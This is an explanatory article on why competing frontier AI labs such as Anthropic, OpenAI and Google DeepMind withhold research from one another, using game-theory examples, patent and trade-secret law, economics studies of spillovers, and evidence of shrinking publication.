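# Why competing AI labs withhold research knowledge from one another

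## What research knowledge does a frontier lab hold, and how can it reach a rival?

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. Training a model means adjusting its parameters, or weights (the billions of numbers that determine how it responds), until it performs well. A lab also accumulates research knowledge about building, testing and securing models, including methods, failed attempts and practical skill. Companies published much of this knowledge in the 2010s but have since published less, in large part because they compete with one another.

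Three American companies lead at the end of 2026: Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; and Google, whose research division Google DeepMind builds Gemini. Pejic (2026) argues in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* that OpenAI is falling out of this group, but he bases this on its losses and access to capital, not on the quality of its models. Meta and SpaceX (which merged with xAI, the developer of Grok) also train large models but have weaker market positions. In China, companies such as Moonshot AI release strong models for anyone to download.

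These companies compete for customers, investors, staff and standing. The venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, in *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*, put business spending on deploying AI at $177 billion, more than four times the market's size a year earlier. Pejic cites Menlo's estimate that Anthropic receives 55 percent of what businesses pay to connect their own software to language models. But Menlo is an investor in Anthropic, and Chang (2026), in *OpenAI narrows gap as Anthropic's Fable 5 loses enterprise momentum*, reported in August that OpenAI was gaining ground, based on the payments company Ramp's records of more than 70,000 US firms.

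Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026, and the average employee's stake was worth more than $40 million at the listing price, according to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*. That much capital pays for computing power and helps a lab keep its employees. Reputation also helps with recruiting. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says many of the company's recruits came because they knew it for some responsible practice.

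### What a lab knows

Some research knowledge fits on a page and some does not, which affects how easily a rival can get hold of it. The main kinds are these:

- Architecture and training methods. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns a model's input into its output, and a training method is a procedure for setting the parameters. A plain example is a rule for the size of the adjustments during training: let them grow over the first few thousand steps, then shrink them gradually.
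- Data preparation. Somebody has to choose the text, code and images that go into training, and work out, for instance, how to find and remove near-identical copies of the same web page.
- Results of failed experiments. A lab may learn that a change which improves small models does nothing for large ones. A rival without that result may pay to discover it again.
- Evaluation methods, such as a test of whether a model can break into a computer network, with scoring that a lucky guess cannot pass.
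- Safety techniques. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series*, Amodei described one that Anthropic devised, constitutional AI, as training a system to follow a set of written principles.
- Skill that staff carry but never write down. An experienced engineer may see from a graph that a training run is about to go wrong, and be unable to state the rule behind the judgement.

Researchers also sort this work by its purpose. Capabilities research makes models able to do more, or do it at lower cost. Safety research aims to prevent models from causing harm, whether through misuse or their own behaviour. The two overlap in dual-use research, which serves safety but also makes models more capable or easier to misuse. For example, customers want models to follow instructions more reliably as much as safety researchers do, so a technique that achieves this serves both purposes.

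### How knowledge travels

Research knowledge has traditionally reached rivals through papers, in which researchers describe their methods. A journal or conference publishes a paper, usually after other specialists have reviewed it. Companies also issue technical reports on their own models, often on a blog and without outside review. A report may explain a method fully or give little more than test scores.

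Code and weights can be more useful to a competitor than a description of the method. Code shows the method as a working program, and weights allow an outsider to run the finished model, examine it and train it further. A model is called open-weight if anyone may download and run its weights, and closed if it is available only through its owner's products or interface. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, argues that whether firms publish in journals or on blogs matters less than whether they release enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it. He made the point in a *Science* article by Celina Zhao, which appears in Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative enterprise spanning the generations*. Weights are the product of training, and even a full set doesn't include the recipe for the data or the list of failed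 experiments.

Hiring can bring in knowledge that the documents omit. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to lead the start-up Character.AI. Three years later, Google reportedly paid $2.7 billion to bring him back, along with key members of his team and the start-up's technology. In June 2026 he announced that he was joining OpenAI (Haranas, 2026, *OpenAI Hires Google Gemini AI Guru*). The $2.7 billion price covered both people and technology, so it gives only a rough idea of what a lab will pay to hire people for what they know.

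Knowledge that spreads through conversation is harder to trace. Former colleagues meet at conferences, and job candidates talk to several labs in the same month. Sometimes a company encourages this. Amodei asks new hires to tell the firms they turned down which Anthropic practice persuaded them to join. He says that after a rival has heard the same reason about five times, it sets up a team to do the same thing. He is describing his own company's influence, but the channel is real, and a lab can use it deliberately when it wants to be copied.

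Selling a product also discloses part of what went into it. Competitors can see that a feature is possible, try it out and look for a way to reproduce it. They can also collect a model's answers and train their own model on them, a practice called distillation. Knowledge can also pass through formal agreements, in which labs license technology to one another, run joint projects or promise to exchange specified information. Unlike a published paper, such a contract can limit who receives the knowledge and what they may do with it.

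### When a training method is a public good

Economists call something a public good if one person's use does not use it up and nobody can keep others from using it. Street lighting is a standard example. A training method always has the first property. If a lab finds a way to cut training costs by a tenth and a rival adopts it, the first lab still saves its tenth and loses only the advantage of being the only lab with those savings.

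At first, the lab decides whether others can use the method. It can store the details on its own servers, show them only to the employees who need them, and bind those employees by contract. Publishing the method turns it from a private asset into a public good, and the lab cannot reverse this once competitors have read the paper.

A lab has less choice about sharing some kinds of knowledge than others. It reveals any feature that users can see as soon as the product goes on sale. By contrast, an engineer with unwritten skill can work for only one lab at a time, so a rival that hires her deprives her old employer of some of that skill, even if she had already taught her colleagues much of what she knew.

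A spillover is a benefit that one firm's research gives to others who did not pay for it. Appropriability is a firm's ability to capture the value of its own discoveries. Large spillovers often go with low appropriability, but not always. A company can earn a great deal from an idea that also helps its competitors if it has something they lack, such as more computing power or a large customer base.

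### The Transformer paper

The Transformer, the architecture underneath today's large language models, is the usual example of a spillover in AI. Eight Google researchers, whose main interest was machine translation, described it in "Attention Is All You Need" in June 2017. The leading systems of the time processed a sentence one word at a time, and each step depended on the one before it. The Transformer instead relies on attention, which calculates how much each word in a passage should count in interpreting each of the others. During training it can do this for all the words at once, which suits chips that perform many calculations in parallel. Developers could therefore train far larger models in a reasonable time.

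"Attention Is All You Need" gave outsiders most of what they needed to repeat the work. It described the calculations, the data and the training settings. The larger of its two main models took three and a half days to train on eight graphics chips, which a competent group elsewhere could afford.

Google used the idea itself, adding BERT, a Transformer-based model, to its search engine in 2019. But OpenAI built its GPT series on the same architecture, and its release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 took Google by surprise. Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* that Google declared a "code red" and reorganised. All eight authors eventually left Google to join or found other companies. Aidan Gomez, an intern at the time of the paper, later co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to businesses.

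Google had patented aspects of the Transformer, but Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told Zhao that he doubts "anybody's paying Google for that" and called the paper a classic cautionary example. This is an outsider's impression, and it leaves open whether Google was unable to charge or never seriously tried. The lesson is also easy to overstate, because Google gained from the Transformer in its own search, translation and Gemini products. Others might have developed the idea even if Google had not published it, since researchers had published the attention mechanism in 2014 and had begun to apply it within a single text by 2016. By publishing, Google gave up the time another group would have needed to put the pieces together. Nobody knows how long that would have been, but the loss was much smaller than everything Google's competitors later built.

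### Why patents protect a drug better than a training method

A patent requires an inventor to publish the invention and in return lets them stop others from using it for a limited time, generally 20 years. If patents worked for AI as they do for medicines, a lab could publish its methods and still make money from them.

A drug's inventor gives up little by publishing, because secrecy would not last anyway. The investment firm TLV Partners explains in *Why biotech patents are worth hundreds of billions* that once a medicine works, competitors know which molecule is responsible, and if it is a simple compound, they can manufacture it from its structure. The patent covers the drug being sold, and the patent's owner can buy a suspected copy and analyse it.

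Companies use training methods internally, and customers who see only a model's answers may be unable to tell which method produced them. A lab that suspects a competitor of using its patented method would therefore have to find out what happened in the competitor's data centre. A patent also requires the lab to disclose the method, which gives competitors a description they could otherwise only have guessed at, perhaps with enough detail to devise a variant the patent doesn't cover. Risk Management Magazine's *Protecting AI Innovation* (2025) cites this disclosure requirement as a reason many organisations keep their AI data and methods confidential instead of seeking patents.

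In AI drug discovery, "everybody patents molecules," Alex Aliper, the president of Insilico Medicine, says in Verseon's *AI for drug discovery is booming, but who owns the patents?* But the industry is still debating whether to patent the algorithms that find them.

The law on what can be patented has added to the difficulty, though less than some accounts suggest. US law excludes abstract ideas, and examiners have often treated machine-learning methods as abstract ideas. Some training methods can still be eligible for patents, although Wright, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, lists tuning methods as unpatentable under current standards, along with training data, model architecture and knowledge of failed approaches. DeepMind applied in January 2019 to patent a way of training one model on a series of tasks, according to Mondaq's *Ex Parte Desjardins Bolsters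 Patent Eligibility for AI-Related Inventions*. The patent office's appeal board held that the claims covered only an abstract idea. In September 2025 a review panel that included the office's director overturned that finding because the method improved how the model itself worked, and in November the director made the decision a precedent.

The panel still rejected DeepMind's claims as obvious, as McDermott Will & Schulte's *Precedential shift* notes. The decision came more than six and a half years after the application, and in that time ChatGPT had appeared and become a mass product. It is also uncertain how far the friendlier approach will hold up in court. Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025) points to a possible conflict with *Recentive*, a recent decision of the federal appeals court that hears patent cases. Even if the law were settled in the labs' favour, infringement would still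 be hard to detect and patents would still be slow to get.

Copyright can protect the text of a program, but not model architecture or training methods (Mondaq, *Can You Keep an AI Secret?*). The remaining option is trade-secret law, which protects valuable confidential information without requiring publication, for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it confidential. A lab can sell access to a closed model and still meet that standard. Courts give weight to measures such as passwords and terms of use, according to the legal blog Written Description (2025), although some have held that a software company loses protection for features that any user can plainly see without having agreed to confidentiality.

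Trade-secret law gives a lab little or no protection against a competitor who reverse-engineers its secret or arrives at it independently, as Mondaq's *Rethinking IP in the Age of AI* points out. A patent would cover independent invention, but a lab that chooses secrecy to keep its method out of print has no claim against a rival whose own researchers develop the same method a few months later.

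## Why can sharing a discovery cost a lab more than it gains?

A spillover can help or hurt the firm it comes from. Other people can use the knowledge to do better research, and some of the benefit returns to the discoverer as new ideas or a larger market. But a recipient that sells to the same customers can also use it to take the discoverer's sales. A lab loses nothing when a hospital trains an X-ray reader with its published method, but it may lose a contract if a competitor uses that method to improve its coding assistant. Because the law does so little to protect a published training method, a lab has to weigh these two effects before it publishes.

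### Two labs with one discovery each

Suppose two labs, A and B, compete in a market worth 100, and each has made one discovery the other lacks. If one lab has both discoveries and the other has only one, the lab with both takes 60 percent of sales. If both labs have the same number of discoveries, they split sales evenly. Each discovery a lab shares increases the market by 10, because better and cheaper products bring in new customers. Sharing itself costs nothing.

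| | B shares | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | A earns 60, B earns 60 | A earns 44, B earns 66 |
| **A withholds** | A earns 66, B earns 44 | A earns 50, B earns 50 |

If labs A and B share their discoveries with each other, the market grows to 120 and each lab gets 60. If only A shares, the market grows to 110, and B takes 60 percent of it because B now holds both discoveries. B then gets 66 and A gets 44.

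A earns more by withholding, whether or not B shares. If B shares, A earns 66 by withholding and 60 by sharing. If B withholds, A earns 50 by withholding and 44 by sharing. B faces the same choice, so both withhold and earn 50 each, although they would earn 60 each if both shared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

A's loss of 6 from sharing is easiest to see when B withholds. A gives up a tenth of the original market, worth 10. It gets back 40 percent of the growth it caused, worth 4, and most of the benefit goes to B.

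Sharing would be profitable if the benefit were large enough. Suppose each shared discovery adds *g* to the market instead of 10. If B withholds, A earns 0.4(100 + *g*) by sharing and 50 by withholding. If B shares, A earns 50 + *g* by sharing and 0.6(100 + *g*) by withholding. In both cases, A earns more by sharing only if 0.4*g* is greater than 10, so *g* must exceed 25. Each lab therefore withholds a discovery that would enlarge the market by less than a quarter, even though both would earn more if both shared.

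### Dealing with the same rival again

Labs make discoveries year after year, so a lab that withholds one now may get nothing from its rival later. Suppose the game repeats with new discoveries each round, and each lab shares until the other withholds, then never shares again. The first lab to withhold gains 6 in that round (66 instead of 60) but loses 10 in every later round (50 instead of 60).

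Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the lab values future payoffs. If it values a payoff in the next round at *d* times the same payoff now, the later losses are equivalent to losing 10*d*/(1 − *d*) today. They outweigh the gain of 6 when *d* is above 6/16, or 0.375. If a round lasts a few months, a company that expects to be in business for years should have a *d* well above that.

The calculation applies when B notices the withholding immediately. If A can withhold for two rounds before B finds out, A collects the extra 6 twice, and *d* must be at least 0.61 for A to keep sharing. With four rounds, *d* must be at least 0.78.

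Secrecy makes such delays likely. B cannot tell from outside whether A has nothing to report or is hiding a discovery. If A's next model is much better, the cause could be a secret method, more computing power or better data. A can also publish a paper that leaves out the one setting that matters. B might learn the truth when it hires one of A's engineers, perhaps a year later. B may also suspect A wrongly and stop sharing, even though A had kept its side of the bargain.

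The prospect of future exchanges does less to encourage sharing by a lab that is well ahead. Suppose A holds both discoveries, B holds one, and A earns 60. If A shares the one B lacks, the market grows to 110 but A's earnings fall to 55. B has nothing to offer in return this round, so A will accept the loss only if it expects B to make useful discoveries later.

### Why the labs cannot simply sell each other the discovery

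When A shares alone, it loses 6 and B gains 16. Both would be better off if B paid A any price between 6 and 16, so why doesn't B pay?

The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that a buyer does not know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then he has acquired it for free. He can judge by what similar information has been worth in the past, but he will then overpay for some items and refuse others he should have bought. He can also pass the information on at almost no cost, so the seller may lose his monopoly after the first sale.

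Strong property rights would solve much of this problem, but Arrow doubted that law could ever fully protect information. Information leaks when it is used and when staff change firms, and it is hard to say where one piece of information ends and a similar one begins. The discoverer is left to use the information privately, which wastes some of its value because others might have used it better.

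Arrow reasoned that society is best served when everyone can use a method for no more than the cost of passing it on, since one firm's use does not use it up. But then nobody would earn anything by discovering it. A market economy pays for invention by letting inventors restrict the use of their inventions, so he expected firms to do too little research and the research they did to be used too little.

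He thought both problems would be worst in basic research, whose main use is as a starting point for further research. Such work is likely to be commercially valuable to a firm only if the firm can keep others from using it, but keeping others out makes invention as a whole less efficient. Early in a field, nobody knows which approach will work, so researchers should try many and drop the poor ones as results come in. To do that, they need everyone's results, including the lists of failed experiments that labs keep to themselves.

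A merger would remove the reason to withhold, since a single owner of both labs would use both discoveries everywhere and earn 120 instead of 100. But Arrow also argued that a monopolist has less reason to invent. He compared a monopolist with an inventor who charges a royalty to a competitive industry, and assumed that both could prevent copying. The monopolist already earns a profit from the old method, so it gains only the difference between the new profit and the old, while the outside inventor has no old profit to lose.

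### Measuring the two effects separately

The two effects are hard to observe separately because firms that use similar technology often sell similar products. In *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013) separated them by measuring how close firms are in technology, based on the fields they patent in, and how close they are in the market, based on the industries they sell in. Some pairs of firms are close in only one of these ways. If research spending by a technological neighbour with different customers raises a firm's productivity, that is the knowledge effect. If research spending by a competitor that uses different technology lowers the firm's market value, that is the lost-sales effect.

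The data covered 705 listed American firms from the early 1980s to 2001. A simple comparison could mislead, because a promising new field might raise research spending and productivity at many firms at once. Bloom and colleagues therefore used changes in federal and state tax breaks for research, which affect research spending for reasons unrelated to scientific opportunity. They found both effects, and the knowledge effect was clearly larger. The return to society from research was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for it.

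Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the exercise with 1,985 firms and accounts up to 2015. They estimated the return on a little extra research at 58 percent for society and 14 percent for the firm. The firms' exposures to the two kinds of closeness were only loosely correlated (0.43), which lets the method separate their effects.

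The averages are less reassuring for frontier labs. The knowledge effect is large partly because much of what a typical firm discovers helps companies that do not compete with it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train similar models with similar methods and sell them to many of the same businesses, so when one lab's discovery reaches another, it is unusually useful to the recipient and unusually harmful to the lab that made it.

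These two studies also measure the effects of firms' research spending, whether or not the firms share their results. A rival that keeps every result secret can still hurt a firm by improving its own products, so explaining the choice to publish requires other evidence.

### Firms publish less science when rivals use it

Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2020), in *Knowledge spillovers and corporate investment in scientific research*, examined that choice more directly by tracing who used each firm's scientific papers. They collected about 800,000 papers and 1.3 million patents from 3,807 listed American manufacturers between 1980 and 2015. They took a citation to a paper in the firm's own patents as a sign that the firm had used its science. They counted a citation in another firm's patent as use by a rival, and gave it more weight the more the two firms' sales overlapped.

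A 1994 survey of industrial laboratory directors suggests that patent citations track real use of research. Directors at firms whose patents cited more corporate papers had rated other firms' research as more important to their own projects.

Arora and colleagues followed the same firms over time and found that a firm published more when its own patents drew on its earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents did. A 10 percent increase in citations by rivals was associated with a drop of about 0.8 percent in the firm's publications. That figure probably understates the effect, because when a topic is fashionable, rivals cite the firm's work more and the firm also publishes more. When they isolated the part of rivals' patenting that resulted from research tax credits, the drop was about 1.5 percent.

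A firm's stock-market value followed the same pattern, rising with the firm's use of its own papers and falling with rivals' use of them. In the tax-credit estimates, about 0.63 citations by the firm itself offset one citation by a rival. The published article, Arora, Belenzon and Sheer (2021), kept the main conclusion that firms balance the benefit of using their own science against the cost of rivals using it.

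Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, one of the most inventive corporate laboratories of the 1970s, developed ideas that Xerox failed to commercialise and that Apple, Microsoft and 3Com turned into products. But the center also invented the laser printer, which was closer to Xerox's main business. Arora and colleagues judge that inventions of this sort still paid for the center, at least for a time.

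Over the 35 years of the study, the balance moved against publishing. The firms' output of papers fell by about 60 percent relative to their sales. Patents became more likely to cite corporate science, but citations by rivals rose by about 350 percent, while citations by the firms themselves rose by only 150 percent. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, the two were equally common in 1990, but citations by rivals were twice as common by 2015. Arora and colleagues roughly estimate that this change accounts for up to 40 percent of the fall in publications. The decline was smallest in the life sciences, and the researchers suggest that strong patents may be the reason, which fits the contrast between drugs and training methods.

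The study does not claim to prove cause and effect. It is also harder to apply to AI because it measures research by counting papers. A firm that publishes less may have cut its research, or it may be doing as much as before and keeping the results to itself. The study treats the decline in papers as a loss of research, but a frontier lab that publishes less while spending more than ever on research must be withholding results. The study's method would also miss much of the knowledge that passes between AI labs, since a lab can use another lab's training technique internally without filing a patent that cites it.

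Publishing hurts a firm mainly by helping a few close competitors, so most uses of its science did it little harm. Papers that drew any citations received 8.6 a year per firm from other companies' patents, but only 3.1 after weighting each citation by how closely the companies competed.

### Why rivals share anyway

Competitors sometimes share useful knowledge. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, von Hippel (1988) interviewed managers at 11 American steel "minimills", which melt scrap in electric furnaces. Ten of the firms routinely traded technical know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. An engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference, who often worked at another mill, and would then owe that person a favour. Some firms trained a competitor's workers without charge or sent their own staff to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

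Nobody at the steel mills kept accounts of the information they exchanged, but the managers traded it deliberately. One at Bayou Steel and another at Chaparral said that exchanges "must be reciprocal." Engineers would not give away information they thought was vital to their firm's position. The exception was Quanex, which allowed no plant visits and said it had nothing to learn from the other mills. It made specialty steel and said that secrecy was normal among its competitors in that market.

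The two-lab example can explain most of this. Suppose a firm that kept a tip about furnace maintenance to itself would get 51 percent of sales, rather than the 60 percent in that example. Sharing the tip then pays even in a single round if it enlarges the market by just over 2 percent. The prospect of a favour next month can also easily outweigh such a small advantage. Von Hippel also analysed the trading as a prisoner's dilemma in *Cooperation Between Competing Firms* (1986).

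Engineers can misjudge which knowledge is vital to their firm. One minimill had found a way to roll a shape that no other minimill could make, and earned an extra $140 a ton from it for several years. Its production staff then explained the method to a competitor at a trade meeting, which infuriated the sales department.

The interviews were mostly by telephone, and von Hippel could not check what managers told him about their own trading. His pilot interviews in other industries suggested that the practice was common among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard (a building panel of pressed wood chips), but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators and producers of a biological enzyme.

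Favours between engineers depend on somebody remembering who helped. Economic theorists have described another kind of exchange that needs no such memory, because each side builds on what the other has just said. Suppose A has an idea that B can develop further, but only if A explains it honestly. If A keeps quiet, it stays one step ahead but automatically misses the improvement that B would have made and passed back.

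In a simple version of this model, two firms keep talking as long as *p* × *b* is at least *s*, where *p* is the probability that the listener comes up with the next idea, *b* is the value of each new idea as a fraction of the previous one's, and *s* is the share of customers for whom the firms compete. If a listener has an 80 percent chance of adding something and each idea is worth 90 percent of the last, *p* × *b* is 0.72, so the firms keep talking if they compete for no more than 72 percent of their customers.

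The exchange breaks down completely if each firm would have had its next idea without the other's help, because neither then loses anything by keeping quiet or misleading the other. The model also implies that the more a firm learns from a conversation, the less reason it has to repeat it to a third firm, because it would give up a larger advantage. Half-formed ideas can therefore travel a long way, while the most valuable ones stay within small groups.

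Firms may also do research so that they can understand other people's, as Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity. Arora and colleagues list it among the standard explanations of why companies do research that others can use. They also mention that a company may attract scientists by letting them do and publish research, and may improve its reputation with investors, customers and regulators.

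In these results, citations by rivals lowered a firm's value, which counts against the argument that firms publish mainly for reputation. If a firm published mainly to show off the quality of its work, those citations would confirm that quality and should raise its value. Reputation may still have been worth something to these firms, but on average it did not make up for the harm.

### With few close rivals and high stakes

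Frontier labs have fewer close competitors than steel mills do and believe a lead is worth more. Having few competitors helps sharing in some ways. In a market of two equal labs, each gets half of any growth that a shared discovery brings, whereas in a market of ten each would get a tenth. Labs can also remember more easily who has returned a favour. But a lab with two or three close rivals knows who will read its paper most carefully, and those rivals have the staff and computing power to use it at once. Their absorptive capacity is a reason not to publish, even though a lab has good reason to build its own by doing research.

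Higher stakes make sharing harder. In the example, the stakes depend on how much of the market goes to a lab that holds both discoveries. The table shows the effect of changing only that market share.

| Share of sales for the lab with both discoveries | Growth per shared discovery at which sharing pays in a single round | Least value of the next round, relative to this one, that sustains sharing when each discovery adds 10 |
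|---|---|---|
| 55 percent | 11 | 0.05 |
| 60 percent | 25 | 0.375 |
| 70 percent | 67 | 0.63 |
| 80 percent | 150 | 0.74 |

If the better-informed lab takes 70 percent of sales, a discovery would have to enlarge the market by two thirds before a lab would share it without expecting anything back. Repeated dealing can still sustain sharing, but the labs have to be more patient, and high stakes can make them less so. A lab that expects the contest to be settled within a few years has fewer future rounds to protect. Suppose it would normally value the next round at 0.9 of the present one, but sees only a 60 percent chance that the two labs will still be competing on similar terms. It then values the next round at 0.54 of the present one, which is enough to sustain sharing when the better-informed lab takes 60 percent of sales, but not when it takes 70 percent.

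Labs probably still trade know-how on small matters, such as a bug in a widely used piece of software or the quirks of a new chip. Under the steel engineers' own rule, though, they would say nothing about a method that could decide which lab has the better model next spring. The mills also had some protections that labs lack. Transport costs had once kept many mills out of each other's markets, and some still tried to trade know-how only with firms that did not compete with them directly, whereas a lab can sell its model to customers anywhere. Visitors to a mill could see much of the equipment, so hiding it was often pointless and a firm that held back was easier to catch, but a visitor to a data centre cannot see how a model was trained.

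The argument from conversation is weaker too. The labs compete for a large share of their customers, which raises the value that *p* × *b* must exceed. A lab with hundreds of capable researchers also has less need to hear the next idea from a competitor. The argument works best for early, speculative research, where an outsider may well see something the lab's own staff have missed and a product is still far off.

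Labs still have a strong reason to publish, because it helps them recruit. Many researchers want their names on papers, and a scientist who has published nothing for three years may find it harder to show her next employer what she can do. But a lab can partly satisfy these researchers by publishing only selected papers. Researchers with a large stake in their lab also have a reason not to publish, since they risk some of their own money when they help a rival.

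Some of the other motives for sharing do not depend on getting knowledge back. A company that earns its money from something else, such as computing services, may gain by giving a model away, and a lab may warn a rival because an accident there would hurt them both. Reputation also matters, because customers, investors and regulators must judge labs whose work they cannot inspect. Yet a lab can impress most of them with a strong product or good test results, without revealing the training method that a competitor would most like to read.

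## How much have the leading labs stopped publishing?

The leading labs still publish a lot, but they now leave out most of what a competitor would need to build a similar model. OpenAI predicted part of this change years in advance.

### From OpenAI's Charter to DeepMind's embargo

OpenAI issued its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018, when it was a non-profit laboratory with no product to sell. It wrote that it published most of its AI research but expected to publish less in the future because of "safety and security concerns". It also expected sharing research on safety, policy and standards to become more important.

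In its Charter, OpenAI described competition as a danger, because a race in the last stages of development might leave no time for precautions, but did not give it as a reason for publishing less. OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, and to start helping it. It predicted that it would publish less, but did not promise to. OpenAI has since revised its principles, and index.vn describes the new version as vaguer, with suggestions for the whole industry in place of OpenAI's own commitments.

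In March 2023 OpenAI, which was already selling access to its models, introduced GPT-4 with a technical report of about a hundred pages. The report omitted the model's size, the details of its architecture, the computing power used to train it, the make-up of its training data and the training method. OpenAI said it withheld these because of competition and the safety implications of large models. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 had given the number of parameters (175 billion), the sources and proportions of the training text, and the main training settings.

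OpenAI revealed in the GPT-4 report that it had predicted some of the model's performance from training runs that used no more than a thousandth of the computing power. Competitors learned that such forecasts were possible but learned little about how to make them reliable. OpenAI also said it planned to give more technical details to outside parties who could advise it on weighing competition and safety against the scientific value of openness.

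Other companies were becoming more secretive too. For a decade they had recruited academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing. Semafor reported that after ChatGPT came out, the top AI firms asked employees to keep their results secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Its sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, who described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing and that the company imposed a six-month embargo on papers it considered "strategic". One current researcher told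 the *Financial Times*, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general ..." (quoted in Márquez).

DeepMind blocked some papers from publication. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about the Gemini models and comparisons that made Gemini look worse than its competitors. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company also held back research on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, a decision ITdaily attributes to a wish not to appear hostile.

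Only the first of these restrictions keeps useful knowledge from a rival. An unflattering comparison would somewhat hurt Google's reputation and perhaps lose it some customers, but it would not help anyone train a better model. A paper on a flaw in an OpenAI model would mostly help OpenAI, by letting it fix the flaw, and might prompt OpenAI to look for flaws in Gemini. All three restrictions are related to competition, but the two-lab example of shared discoveries describes only the protection of Gemini's methods.

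In reply, DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research with academics. ITdaily traces the change to Google's 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory. The scientists were anonymous, and some had left the company, at least one because of the restrictions, so they may have described the policy at its worst. But in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, confirmed the motive on the record. He told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that there was "so much commercial pressure" that some things could no longer be shared as openly. He called this a shame but understandable.

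Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai, told The Next Web that she found it hard to imagine DeepMind releasing a project as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins, and more than two million researchers have used its second version. It is a doubtful example, though, because a chatbot company cannot do much with a protein model. DeepMind could publish a similar model without helping Gemini's competitors.

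### Most AI start-ups publish nothing

John Ioannidis, a Stanford researcher who studies how science is done, and his colleagues counted the papers that AI companies actually produce in a preprint posted in July 2026. In 2015, Ioannidis had been the first to draw public attention to the lack of peer-reviewed research from Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that turned out to be a fraud. He wanted to know whether AI companies followed a similar pattern.

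*超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper"), by 许 (2026) in *China Science Daily*, describes a study of AI "unicorns", private companies valued at more than a billion dollars. The study covered all 317 that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. The researchers searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints, and counted only those whose first or corresponding author was from the company, a sign that it had contributed substantially to the work. More than half of the companies had none. The others had 2,077 between them, of which 1,389 had been peer reviewed and 688 were preprints.

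Citations were even more concentrated than papers. The top 5 percent of companies, about 16 of them, received over 90 percent of all citations, and OpenAI alone received nearly 40 percent.

The study is therefore better evidence about the wider group of start-ups than about the frontier labs. Many of those start-ups build products on models that other companies trained, and may have no discoveries to withhold. The sample excludes Google and Meta because neither is a private start-up. OpenAI, which openly explained why it withheld details of GPT-4, ranks as the most influential publisher in the sample.

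OpenAI's 40 percent is also weak evidence of how much it publishes now. Papers collect citations for years, so a total that runs to 2025 depends heavily on work OpenAI published before 2023, including the GPT-3 paper. OpenAI could have ranked first even if it had stopped publishing in 2023.

The study also found that only eight of OpenAI's roughly 4,500 employees had published five or more papers that met its criteria. This is weaker evidence of secrecy than it seems, because many of the company's employees sell, support or maintain products. Large AI papers also often have dozens of authors, and the study would count a researcher listed in the middle of twenty such papers as having published nothing.

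The unicorns produced about one in a thousand of all AI papers published in 2025. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, found that industry as a whole produced 11.5 percent of 2024 AI publications whose authors' affiliations were known. The two figures cover different years and were calculated differently, but the gap is so wide that nearly all of industry's papers must come from companies outside the study, such as Google and Microsoft.

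### What developers disclose about their models

For its AI Index, Stanford HAI examined whether developers released the training code for notable models. It used a list from the research organisation Epoch AI, which selects models for advancing the state of the art, for historical significance or for being highly cited. Of the 95 models listed for 2025, developers released 80 without training code and only four with open-source training code. In 2020 the two groups were about the same size.

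Releasing training code is a strict test of openness. Developers often publish a model's weights but not its training code, so the figure of 80 includes many models that outsiders can run and modify. The list also covers only selected models, and its composition changes from year to year.

Stanford HAI found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not disclosed the size, amount of training data or length of training run for several of their most resource-intensive recent models, though each could be stated in one line. The largest publicly reported models have stayed near a trillion parameters for three years, but the labs with the most computing power have stopped reporting model sizes, so this may not mean that growth has halted. Outsiders can still estimate the computing power used in training from the hardware or the test results, and those estimates have continued to rise.

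The Foundation Model Transparency Index covers a wider range of information. Its researchers, based mainly at Stanford, score each developer out of 100 for what it makes public about its data, computing power, models and their use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third edition, reported that the average score had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36.

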